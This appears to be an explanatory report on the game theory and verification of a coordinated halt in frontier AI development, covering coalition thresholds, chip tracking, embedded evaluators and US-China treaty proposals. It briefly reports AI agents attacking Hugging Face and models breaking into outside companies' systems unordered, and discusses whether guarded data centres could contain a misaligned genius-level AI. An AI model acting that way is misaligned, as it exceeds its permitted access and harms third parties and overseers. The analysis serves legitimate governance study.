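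Under a contract with a participation threshold of five, every company should sign, because each gets 2 if all five sign and nothing if any refuses. But any one company can veto the halt. A threshold of four removes the veto but lets one company free-ride. Four companies sign and get 1 each, while the fifth gets 4, twice what it would get if everyone halted. Each company would therefore like to be the one left out, and may hurry to rule out signing before its rivals do.

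### Why the veto may be a bluff

If Elm refuses to sign the five-company version, the other four can give up and get nothing, or rewrite the contract for four and get 1 each. Elm can see that they would rather rewrite it, so it refuses.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), by the economist Scott Barrett, studies agreements that no outside authority can enforce. His later article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that once there are three or more parties, the chance to renegotiate may make it impossible to design a treaty that keeps everyone in.

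McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, set out a standard version of the theory, in which the members of a group do whatever is best for the group as a whole. The stable group is the smallest one that does not lose by acting. Its size is the cost of acting divided by the benefit to each party, rounded up. In the example, the cost is 3 and the benefit is 1, so the stable group has three companies, and they only break even.

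The theory also predicts that the largest groups form when there is least to gain. If halting cost 4.5, all five companies would have to join, and each would gain only 0.5. If it cost 1.5, a halt by all five would be worth 3.5 to each, but only two would join and the other three would benefit without halting.

A treaty can also attract everyone by requiring very little. Barrett describes a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" agreements. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, looks like the shallow kind. It commits them to safety controls and audits but is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

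### Blocked coalitions and unknown danger points

McEvoy and Stranlund tested the theory on students in groups of ten. When a coalition reached its threshold, every member earned more than they would have without a coalition, but outsiders earned even more. Purely self-interested players should have formed a coalition every time.

| Threshold | Outsiders earn 7 more than members | Outsiders earn 15 more than members |
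|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 96 percent formed | 75 percent formed |
| 6 members | 87 percent formed | 62 percent formed |

Some students seem to have preferred no coalition to one that rewarded free-riders. Birch's board might feel the same about Elm, especially as Elm is a competitor. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) found a similar pattern when players voted on the threshold. The rule worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to join, but players often blocked profitable coalitions that left room for free-riders. That favours a threshold of five despite the veto. Powerful parties may push for a lower one, since *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* finds that a country with enough bargaining power can negotiate a rule that lets it stay out.

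Fear of a disaster can sometimes get a group to cooperate without a contract. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), students in groups of ten bought tokens for a common pot. Each student could buy up to ten tokens at 10 cents each and ten more at one euro each. Every token in the pot paid each student 5 cents, but if the pot held fewer than 150 tokens, each student lost 15 euros. The students could make non-binding pledges first.

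Eight of the ten groups reached 150 tokens. When the students knew the danger point but not the size of the loss, which could be from 10 to 20 euros, all ten groups reached 150. But when the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, all 20 groups met with disaster. These groups contributed just under 80 tokens on average, and most students gave less than they had pledged.

The difference comes from the effect of one more token. If the danger point is known to be 150 and the pot holds 149, the next token saves its buyer 15 euros. If the danger point could be anywhere in a range of 100 tokens, the next token lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents. The token costs 95 cents after the 5 cents that come back, so buying it makes sense only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 tokens.

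Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups in ten guaranteed that they would avoid disaster, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided it.

Nobody knows how capable an AI model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe, so AI is probably well past that point. Each company can tell itself that one more training run is unlikely to cause the catastrophe. Companies could agree to treat a test result as the danger point instead, but failing a test does no harm in itself, so the contract would have to penalize any company that carried on.

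### What an AI outsider can take

In the example, Elm gains from the others' halt but does not harm them. In reality the signers could lose customers and staff to Elm, much as a company that halts alone would, and might never recover their lead. AI shares fell after the chief executives called for a slowdown in September, as Connor Martin noted in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, so investors might well reward a company that kept going. Suppose that being the only one still training raises Elm's payoff by 4 and lowers each signer's by 2. Elm then gets 8 and each of the four signers gets −1, so the signers would do better with no contract.

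Elm could also cause the catastrophe that the others stopped to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. In the extreme case, five halts bring 5 units of safety and four bring none. Leaving aside any lead it might gain, Elm would then get nothing by staying out and 2 by joining, so it could not free-ride. A company that accepted this would join, so those still outside would be the ones that thought the danger was small or the prize was worth the risk. Offering them more safety would not persuade them.

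*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has a simple formula for two rivals that also helps with outsiders. It values mutual restraint at 1 and losing the race at 0. Breaking away pays if

(value of winning) × (chance of no catastrophe) × (chance of winning) > 1.

If winning is worth 3 and the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent, Elm should stay out if it has more than about a 42 percent chance of winning. The others can either try to lower that chance or make membership worth more. If membership were worth 1.5, Elm would need more than a 62 percent chance of winning to gain by staying out.

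### Making it pay to join

A contract could require more of its signers as more companies join. With four signatures, the companies might only slow down, at 40 percent of the cost of a full halt and with 40 percent of the benefit. A fifth signature would commit them all to a full halt. Elm would then do better by joining, which would give it 2, than by staying out, which would give it 1.6. But the other four would get only 0.4 each from slowing down, and they could get 1 each by halting fully without Elm. Elm may therefore refuse to sign and wait for them to do that, as it could if the contract required five signatures to take effect.

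The signers could instead halt only while Elm stays a set distance behind. This resembles a stable pattern in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, in which the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower races throughout. If Elm is ten months behind and the contract ends the halt when it comes within three, the halt would last seven months at Elm's normal speed. Elm might stop just short of the three-month limit if it valued the halt, but otherwise it would force the others to restart with a competitor close behind. The signers would also have to know about Elm's unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

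The distance between leader and follower should be measured in time rather than test scores. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and needs a year to catch a leader that has halted, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate for China. If both halt development for two years but keep adding chips, the follower could then close the same gap in less than six months. An outsider that trained little but kept buying chips would therefore steadily reduce the time it needed to catch up.

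The four signers could gain by paying Elm to join. Elm's halt is worth 1 to each of them, and Elm needs a little more than 2 to make up for losing its free ride. If each signer pays 0.75, Elm gets 5 in total, and the signers keep 1.25 each instead of 1. But then every company wants to be the one that refuses and gets paid. Barrett argues that such side payments by themselves do almost nothing to make a self-enforcing treaty more ambitious. They make more sense for a party with its own reason to refuse. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, rich countries helped poor ones with the cost of complying. The AI equivalent might be a small developer that a long halt would bankrupt.

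A coalition can shut Elm out of its markets and data centres, though not out of the benefits of a safer world. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal under which countries could be certified as safe only if they restricted trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If access to shared computing power added 1 to each member's payoff and trade limits reduced an outsider's payoff by 1.5, Elm would get 3 by joining and 2.5 by staying out.

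The Montreal Protocol's threat of trade sanctions did much to persuade countries to join. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may doubt that members will carry out the threat. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was credible mainly because members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty. AI companies that halted would have the same fear about Elm. But Alder and Birch cannot close a market to Elm by themselves, so they would need governments or chip suppliers to act.

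### Can a coalition that controls the chips do without the rest?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that it can. The team was answering the objection that countries outside its proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would simply build superintelligence themselves. Its argument runs as follows:

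- American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips that frontier training needs, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that etch the finest circuits.
- A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could cut outsiders off from new chips and from the equipment to make them. It would gather its own chips in monitored data centres, so that outsiders could not use them remotely.
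- The chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.
- Members would forbid their citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere, and would pay for AI developers to move into safer work.
- If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

The argument is strong if the country staying out is small and has few chips of its own. It is much weaker if China stays out, because China has its own developers and is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain, though the team says progress is slow. "Partial membership" here means the coalition can do without most countries, as long as it has the few that matter most.

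Even then, better algorithms are a serious problem. The team concedes that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, but expects this to take many years for a country with few chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the same institute, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. An outsider with a thousandth of the computing power it needs would have enough in a little over six years at the slow rate, or in 20 months at the fast rate. A coalition that stopped most of the world's AI research would slow this down, though nobody can say by how much.

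Denying outsiders chips also works better against training than against use. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. If someone steals or copies a model that can do AI research by itself, even a small cluster becomes dangerous. The coalition therefore has to form before such models spread, and the team agrees that waiting makes its plan harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that limits on chips encourage outsiders to smuggle them, make their own and look for methods that need fewer.

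The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The world could survive one more nuclear power, but the team believes it could not survive a single superintelligence built with present methods. So a system that stops nearly every outsider could still fail, and the team itself says that a pause without global coverage cannot remove the risk completely. Such a system might still be worth having for the years it gained.

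Finding a secret project would not be enough to stop it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on one analysis that found it possible to detect undeclared sites with computing power equal to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper does not specify what should happen after a site is found. Members might hesitate to attack the data centres of an outsider with nuclear weapons, and an outsider that expected this would have less reason to stop.

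### Open models and companies just behind

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, they cannot undo the release. Websites can take a model down but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

If Elm reached the level at which Alder had halted and then published its model's weights, everybody would have that model, including countries that the coalition had denied the chips to train one. Signers could also help outsiders by accident. If Dogwood published its best model just before halting, Elm could build on it during the halt. A contract should therefore forbid signers to release weights during the halt, and perhaps for some months before.

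An open developer gives away much of its lead, so it has less to gain from being the only one still training. Gan's work on shared hazard covers the extreme case, in which every company publishes every finding at once. None could then get ahead, and each would choose the slower pace that suited them all. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Gan's case also differs from one in which a single open company keeps training while four others have stopped.

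A company ten months behind the frontier, such as Elm, can free-ride on the others' halt and catch up at the same time. Its own halt would add little safety until it came near the frontier, so the contract need not require it to stop at once. The contract could instead cap Elm's models at the level of the best model that existed when the halt began. Signing would then restrict Elm little at first, and inspectors would already be working in its data centres by the time it could gain from breaking the rules.

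Alder would give up its lead to get this. The ceiling would also leave more companies at the frontier, each able to break away. Gan's model suggests that the more rivals a lab has, the bigger the cut in risk it wants before it accepts another month of delay. Going from three labs to four raises the required cut by more than a quarter.

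## How could each party know that the others have stopped?

A company that promises to halt if its rivals do will halt only when it believes they have, so whether it acts on the promise depends on its evidence about them. In the assurance game described earlier, Alder should halt only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Birch has halted. Suppose Alder is 50 percent sure before inspectors report finding no training at Birch. If the inspectors would miss a secret training run 60 percent of the time, and would correctly clear Birch 95 percent of the time if it had halted, Alder's confidence rises only to 61 percent and it keeps training. If they would miss a secret run only 20 percent of the time, Alder's confidence rises to 83 percent and it halts.

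Anthropic's June essay used the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to watch what came out. Inspectors of an AI halt would have much more to look for: large training runs, smaller research runs, AI models doing AI research, and undeclared data centres.

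### Counting the chips

Most plans begin by finding the chips that large training runs need. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor how the chips are used.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), which covers the technical case for the treaty, that companies tend to announce them. They also use a lot of electricity. One H100, a common AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Satellites can photograph the buildings and the cooling equipment. These checks already work and reveal few secrets,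 but they show only that a data centre exists.

New chips are also easy to track, at least in principle. Scher estimates, while calling the figure speculative, that about three factories make the central part of nearly all AI chips. Inspectors could count what leaves those factories. Chips already sold are harder to track, because each country would have to trust the others' reports. For example, China might say it had told its citizens to register their chips, but the United States would not know how many had.

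Suppose sales records show that a country bought a million H100s, but it declares only 960,000. Some of the missing 40,000 may have broken or gone abroad, and others may be in a hidden data centre. Even a 1 percent error would leave 10,000 chips unexplained. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on an estimate that outsiders could detect an undeclared site once it reaches roughly that size. Sales records also show how much each buyer bought, so companies might prefer to give them to a neutral body that reports only the discrepancies.

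Scher says it is unclear whether anyone could reliably find small data centres. The draft treaty forbids more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. It relies on several imperfect means of enforcement, including reporting laws, police work, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and challenge inspections, in which one country asks to visit a suspicious site in another. Intelligence agencies can look without permission, which makes them useful against a determined cheat. But they often refuse to reveal how they know something, and an accusation without evidence may not persuade the other parties.

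### Telling training from other work

Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to train a new model. The draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to pass the higher limit, but 10,000 would take about three days. An inspector who came once a month could miss the three-day run entirely.

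Scher describes three ways to check what work the chips are doing, though in August 2025 he called this whole field early-stage research. One way is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, groups of perhaps 64 chips must constantly send one another updates to the model, while groups that serve customers have little to exchange. With slow connections, the chips could still serve customers but would be very inefficient at training together. Inspectors would need to see the cables and network equipment but not the company's code. Better methods of training across distant sites would weaken this check.

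A company could also keep records of what its chips did, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work to see whether they get the same results. If 5 percent of the pieces were falsely recorded and the inspectors reran 100, they would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1 percent were falsely recorded, the chance would be about 10 percent. Rerunning the work exposes code and data, so the parties would probably want to do it in a sealed facility that reported only whether the results matched.

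Scher's "gold standard" is chips that report what kind of work they are doing. Their reports could reveal very little about the content of that work, which would protect secrets better than a human inspector could. But the people being monitored, possibly including governments, would physically control the chips, and current chips are not secure enough against such owners. The draft treaty therefore starts with inspectors who have ongoing physical access, and would move to tamper-resistant chips once they exist.

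| Means of checking | What it can show | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Works now | Very little |
| Chip production and sales records | Chips that are missing | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones | Customers and order sizes |
| Inspectors at data centres | Which chips are installed and running | Could start once the owners agree | Equipment and layout |
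| Slow connections between chips | That a large joint run is impractical | Early research | Network design |
| Rerunning samples of work | False records | Early research | Code and data, unless the site is sealed |
| Reports from the chips | The type of work | Not yet secure enough | Possibly very little |
| Evaluators inside companies | Plans, research and internal use of AI | In use at Anthropic | A great deal |
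| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden projects | In use but unpredictable | Whatever the source knows |

### Research, and the AI that does it

A test of a new algorithm may need only a few chips for a few days. It can run in a data centre that is busy with permitted work, where neither satellites nor chip counts would reveal it. The draft treaty would ban such research and monitor compliance in several ways, but Scher concedes that this monitoring "looks pretty hard" and is one of the plan's weak points.

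Employees are probably the best source of information about secret projects. If 200 employees know about a project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 87 percent. With 20 employees, it is 18 percent. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but colleagues influence one another, and some governments punish informers severely. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme lasted two decades despite its size.

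AI models that do research make this worse, because a company can get a lot of work done with fewer people who might talk. Outsiders also can't distinguish a model writing code to improve its successor from one writing code for a customer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for outsiders to follow: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power between uses. During a halt, the division of computing power would matter most. A company that had stopped would report almost no computing power under capabilities research, but outsiders could rely on that figure only if somebody independent had checked how the company labelled its work.

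### What evaluators can see at Anthropic

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step" for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The update compares the team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them.

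According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR gets free use of AI models from the companies it evaluates, but it receives no fee from Anthropic and accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which still fell under older terms, though Anthropic changed little. It has now given up the veto but can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. Anthropic decides what belongs in a category, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

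The first large test of this kind of access came on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held some 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

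METR did publish conclusions that were awkward for its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report said it was plausible that the speedup exceeded a factor of two.

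But Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa notes. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would matter a great deal in a halt. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Suppose Anthropic halted and OpenAI wanted proof. With its present access, a METR team could probably confirm that the training runs on Anthropic's internal schedule had stopped, that the newest internal model was scoring no better than before, and that researchers said they had moved to other work. The team could not guarantee that it had seen every chip or project. It also could not tell Anthropic whether OpenAI had stopped. By mid-October, OpenAI had announced no plan to give evaluators similar access,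 and until it did, Anthropic would have the same doubts about OpenAI.

OpenAI would also have to trust METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, the team is small, and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. The last problem is a little less serious in a halt than in ordinary oversight, because a company that expelled its evaluators would immediately alarm its rivals. A company that slowly narrowed their access would be harder to judge. The parties could write evaluators' access into their contract and let each company choose some of its rivals' evaluators.

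Those evaluators would hold valuable secrets from competing companies. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of the organisation's keys to public AI models in March that year and probed its infrastructure in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both attacks as near misses and spent more on security. Evaluators with access to five frontier companies would be a much more attractive target.

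Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she says she thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" most safety claims, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators. Her objection is serious for a halt that begins or ends when a model is "safe". It applies less to a claim like "Alder has started no large training run since 10 May", which is either true or false. A rival mostly needs to know whether that claim is true, so Alder could keep more of the evidence secret than a scientist would like.

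### How fast must detection be?

Suppose Birch breaks the halt in secret. It gains g a month until the others discover the breach, and it loses l a month from then on, because they punish it or resume their own development. Birch discounts the future at a rate of r a month. If the detection delay is D months, its gains are worth g(1 − e⁻ʳᴰ)/r today and its later losses cost it l × e⁻ʳᴰ/r. Cheating does not pay if the losses are at least as large as the gains, which is true when

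D ≤ ln(1 + l/g) / r.

If the gain and the loss are equal and r is 0.1, the others have about seven months to discover the breach. At that rate, Birch values a dollar a year from now at about 30 cents. That discount rate is very high by ordinary standards, but it may suit a company that expects new rivals, laws or technology to change its position soon.

| Loss per month after discovery | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
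|---|---|---|---|
| Half the monthly gain | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Equal to the monthly gain | 14 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| Three times the monthly gain | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months |

Tripling the penalty only doubles the time available. That time also has to cover everything that happens before the others respond. If an auditor takes two weeks to rule and the other companies take a month to restart, a seven-month limit leaves five and a half months to detect a violation.

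The formula assumes that someone will eventually discover the breach. If the chance of discovery is only 80 percent, the limit in the main example falls from seven months to less than five. At 50 percent it falls to zero, and faster inspections cannot make up for breaches that nobody ever finds. This is why small undeclared sites are a problem.

The result fails if Birch gains a decisive lead before the others find out. Suppose five months of secret work gives Birch a model so good at AI research that nobody can catch up. If the others found out in month six, they would be within the seven-month limit, but they could no longer impose the loss l, and Birch would go on gaining. The others must therefore detect cheating and respond in less time than a cheat needs to gain a decisive lead, and a larger stated penalty does not change that.

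Nobody knows how long that time is, but it is probably getting shorter. If METR's central estimate is right and a secret project kept up the same pace, it could make in five months the progress that used to take ten. Inspections that were frequent enough in 2025 might be too infrequent now.

### How often will there be a false alarm?

Faster detection usually means acting on weaker evidence, which leads to more false alarms. If each company has the 2 percent monthly risk of a false alarm used in the earlier contract example, five parties that all keep to the halt have about a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of at least one false alarm within a year. If the halt dissolved at the first alarm, it would have only an even chance of lasting seven months.

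For such a halt to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a year, each party's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.18 percent a month, or roughly one false alarm every 47 years. No method in the table above is likely to be that accurate.

Most alarms would also be false if cheating were rare. If a given party had a 0.5 percent chance of cheating in any month, and the checks caught cheating 80 percent of the time with a 2 percent false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in six would be genuine. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, and only a proven breach should trigger the graded responses described earlier. If a second inspection cleared 95 percent of the innocent parties flagged by the first, the chance of at least one uncorrected false alarm in a year would fall from 70 percent to about 6 percent.

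If Birch were guilty, it would keep gaining during the second inspection. Inspectors who already work in its offices could finish in days, while a team that had to negotiate a visit might need months. Birch could also agree beforehand to pause any work under suspicion until the inspectors finished. That would delay an innocent company by a few days, but it would stop a guilty one from benefiting from a slow inspection.

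### Is a limit on pace easier to check than a full halt?

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November that each company adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss usually means a more capable model. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

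An evaluator could measure the loss of a finished model and report a single number, which would reveal much less than its code or training data. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Better software around a model can have a similar effect. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, says it could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

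A full halt on large training runs is easier to verify than a limit on pace. Under a halt, any large run an inspector finds is a breach, so the inspector doesn't have to measure how capable the model will be or decide whether the company's safety work has reached a milestone. Under a limit on pace, the same run might be legal. The company would have a permitted reason to have the staff, chips and data in place, and the inspector would have to work out how far the company intended to take the training.

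Waiting periods fall in between. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, evaluators would need to know when the company finished training a model and how employees used it over the next two weeks. Internal records could show both, but evaluators who visited monthly would discover a breach only after the wait was over.

Small-scale research is about equally hard to check under either arrangement if both restrict it, but pacing makes cheating less tempting. A month of secret work at full speed puts Birch a month further ahead if everyone else has stopped, but only half a month if everyone else is moving at half speed. In the formula above, halving g while l stays the same raises the time allowed for detection from seven months to 11. If the collapse of a pacing agreement would also hurt Birch only half as much as the collapse of a halt, the limit goes back to seven months.

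## Could the United States and China halt together?

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had publicly proposed a joint halt. The detailed proposals come from researchers and campaigners, who disagree about how much should stop and for how long.

### Three proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written the most complete draft treaty for a joint halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier.

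An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could make new decisions only if both agreed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors from both countries would also have to approve any run above 10²² operations. Each government could therefore block the other's medium-sized projects, and either could extend the halt indefinitely by refusing to raise the limits.

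Consensus works badly when one of the two members is the suspect. Read literally, the draft requires China's consent before the council can find that China cheated. The draft therefore also lets any member act alone on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. That member should normally begin with sanctions or visa bans but may go on to sabotage or military strikes, and the others promise not to retaliate. Either country seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own data centres.

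The treaty would have no end date. MIRI's researchers think the halt might have to last decades. They would consider lifting it once alignment research had a record of success over many years and governments had strong controls on misuse. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over. The researchers also mention a stronger safeguard that would let each country permanently switch off the other's clusters.

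The AI Futures Project would let development resume much sooner. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario of what it thinks governments should do. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world first stops new training runs while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. In *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, also uses the name loosely for any global pause.

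In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes the next stage. Companies train their models in data centres that both governments audit, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and set those models to work on alignment. Other countries get access to the AI and a share of the wealth but no real vote.

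The AI Futures Project doesn't want a much longer halt because it expects any agreement to fail eventually. It estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country that secretly kept the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then. The group is still sympathetic to stopping completely, which it calls Plan S. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 quotes the group's view that the choice may depend partly on how optimistic someone is about the future of a US-China deal.

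MIRI mainly disagrees with Plan A about using very capable AI to solve alignment. Its researchers call this an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to do such research may be misaligned, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Plan A relies on keeping the models in guarded data centres that they couldn't escape even if they tried to. Someone who doubts that guards and monitoring would contain a genius-level AI has reason to prefer MIRI's longer halt.

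The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asks individual countries to act first, and wants the United States, or even California alone, to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. But it does not expect any country to pause for long while others continue, so its main goal is a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. If that treaty needed all 193 signatures to take effect, any country could block it, just as holdouts have kept the nuclear test-ban treaty out of force. PauseAI's proposed limit on computing power, 10²⁵ operations, is also out of date, because developers had trained about 30 models above it by 2025.

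| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | The US and China, then as many others as possible | The US and China, with others as near-voteless partners | Every UN member |
| When it takes effect | No stated threshold | When the US and China agree | No stated threshold for the treaty |
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | All new training runs, then anything above a shared ceiling | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 |
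| Who decides | The US and China, by consensus | The US and China, jointly | A new international agency |
| What ends it | Solutions to the main dangers, perhaps after decades | The ceiling rises in steps, with superintelligence around 2040 | Guaranteed safety and democratic control, or nothing |
| Does one country halt first? | No | No | Yes, preferably the US |

MIRI would not rely on one country because it estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, has since gone further than Plan A by recommending that the United States pause before the talks begin.

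### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 24 September 2026 and agreed to keep talking about AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel to communicate about incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title does not mean that they discussed machines far smarter than people. The quoted passages do not mention slowing or stopping AI development.

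The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. American models have already broken into outside companies' systems without anyone ordering them to. If one did the same to a Chinese power company, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident. MIRI's staged path to a treaty includes secure channels of this kind, but puts them after a joint declaration in which both countries promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The channels are followed by yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs.

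Five days after the summit, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". China is not a party to the accord, which sets no limit on the speed of development. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

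President Trump had turned down further cooperation with China by 2 October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). There is some public pressure for cooperation. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

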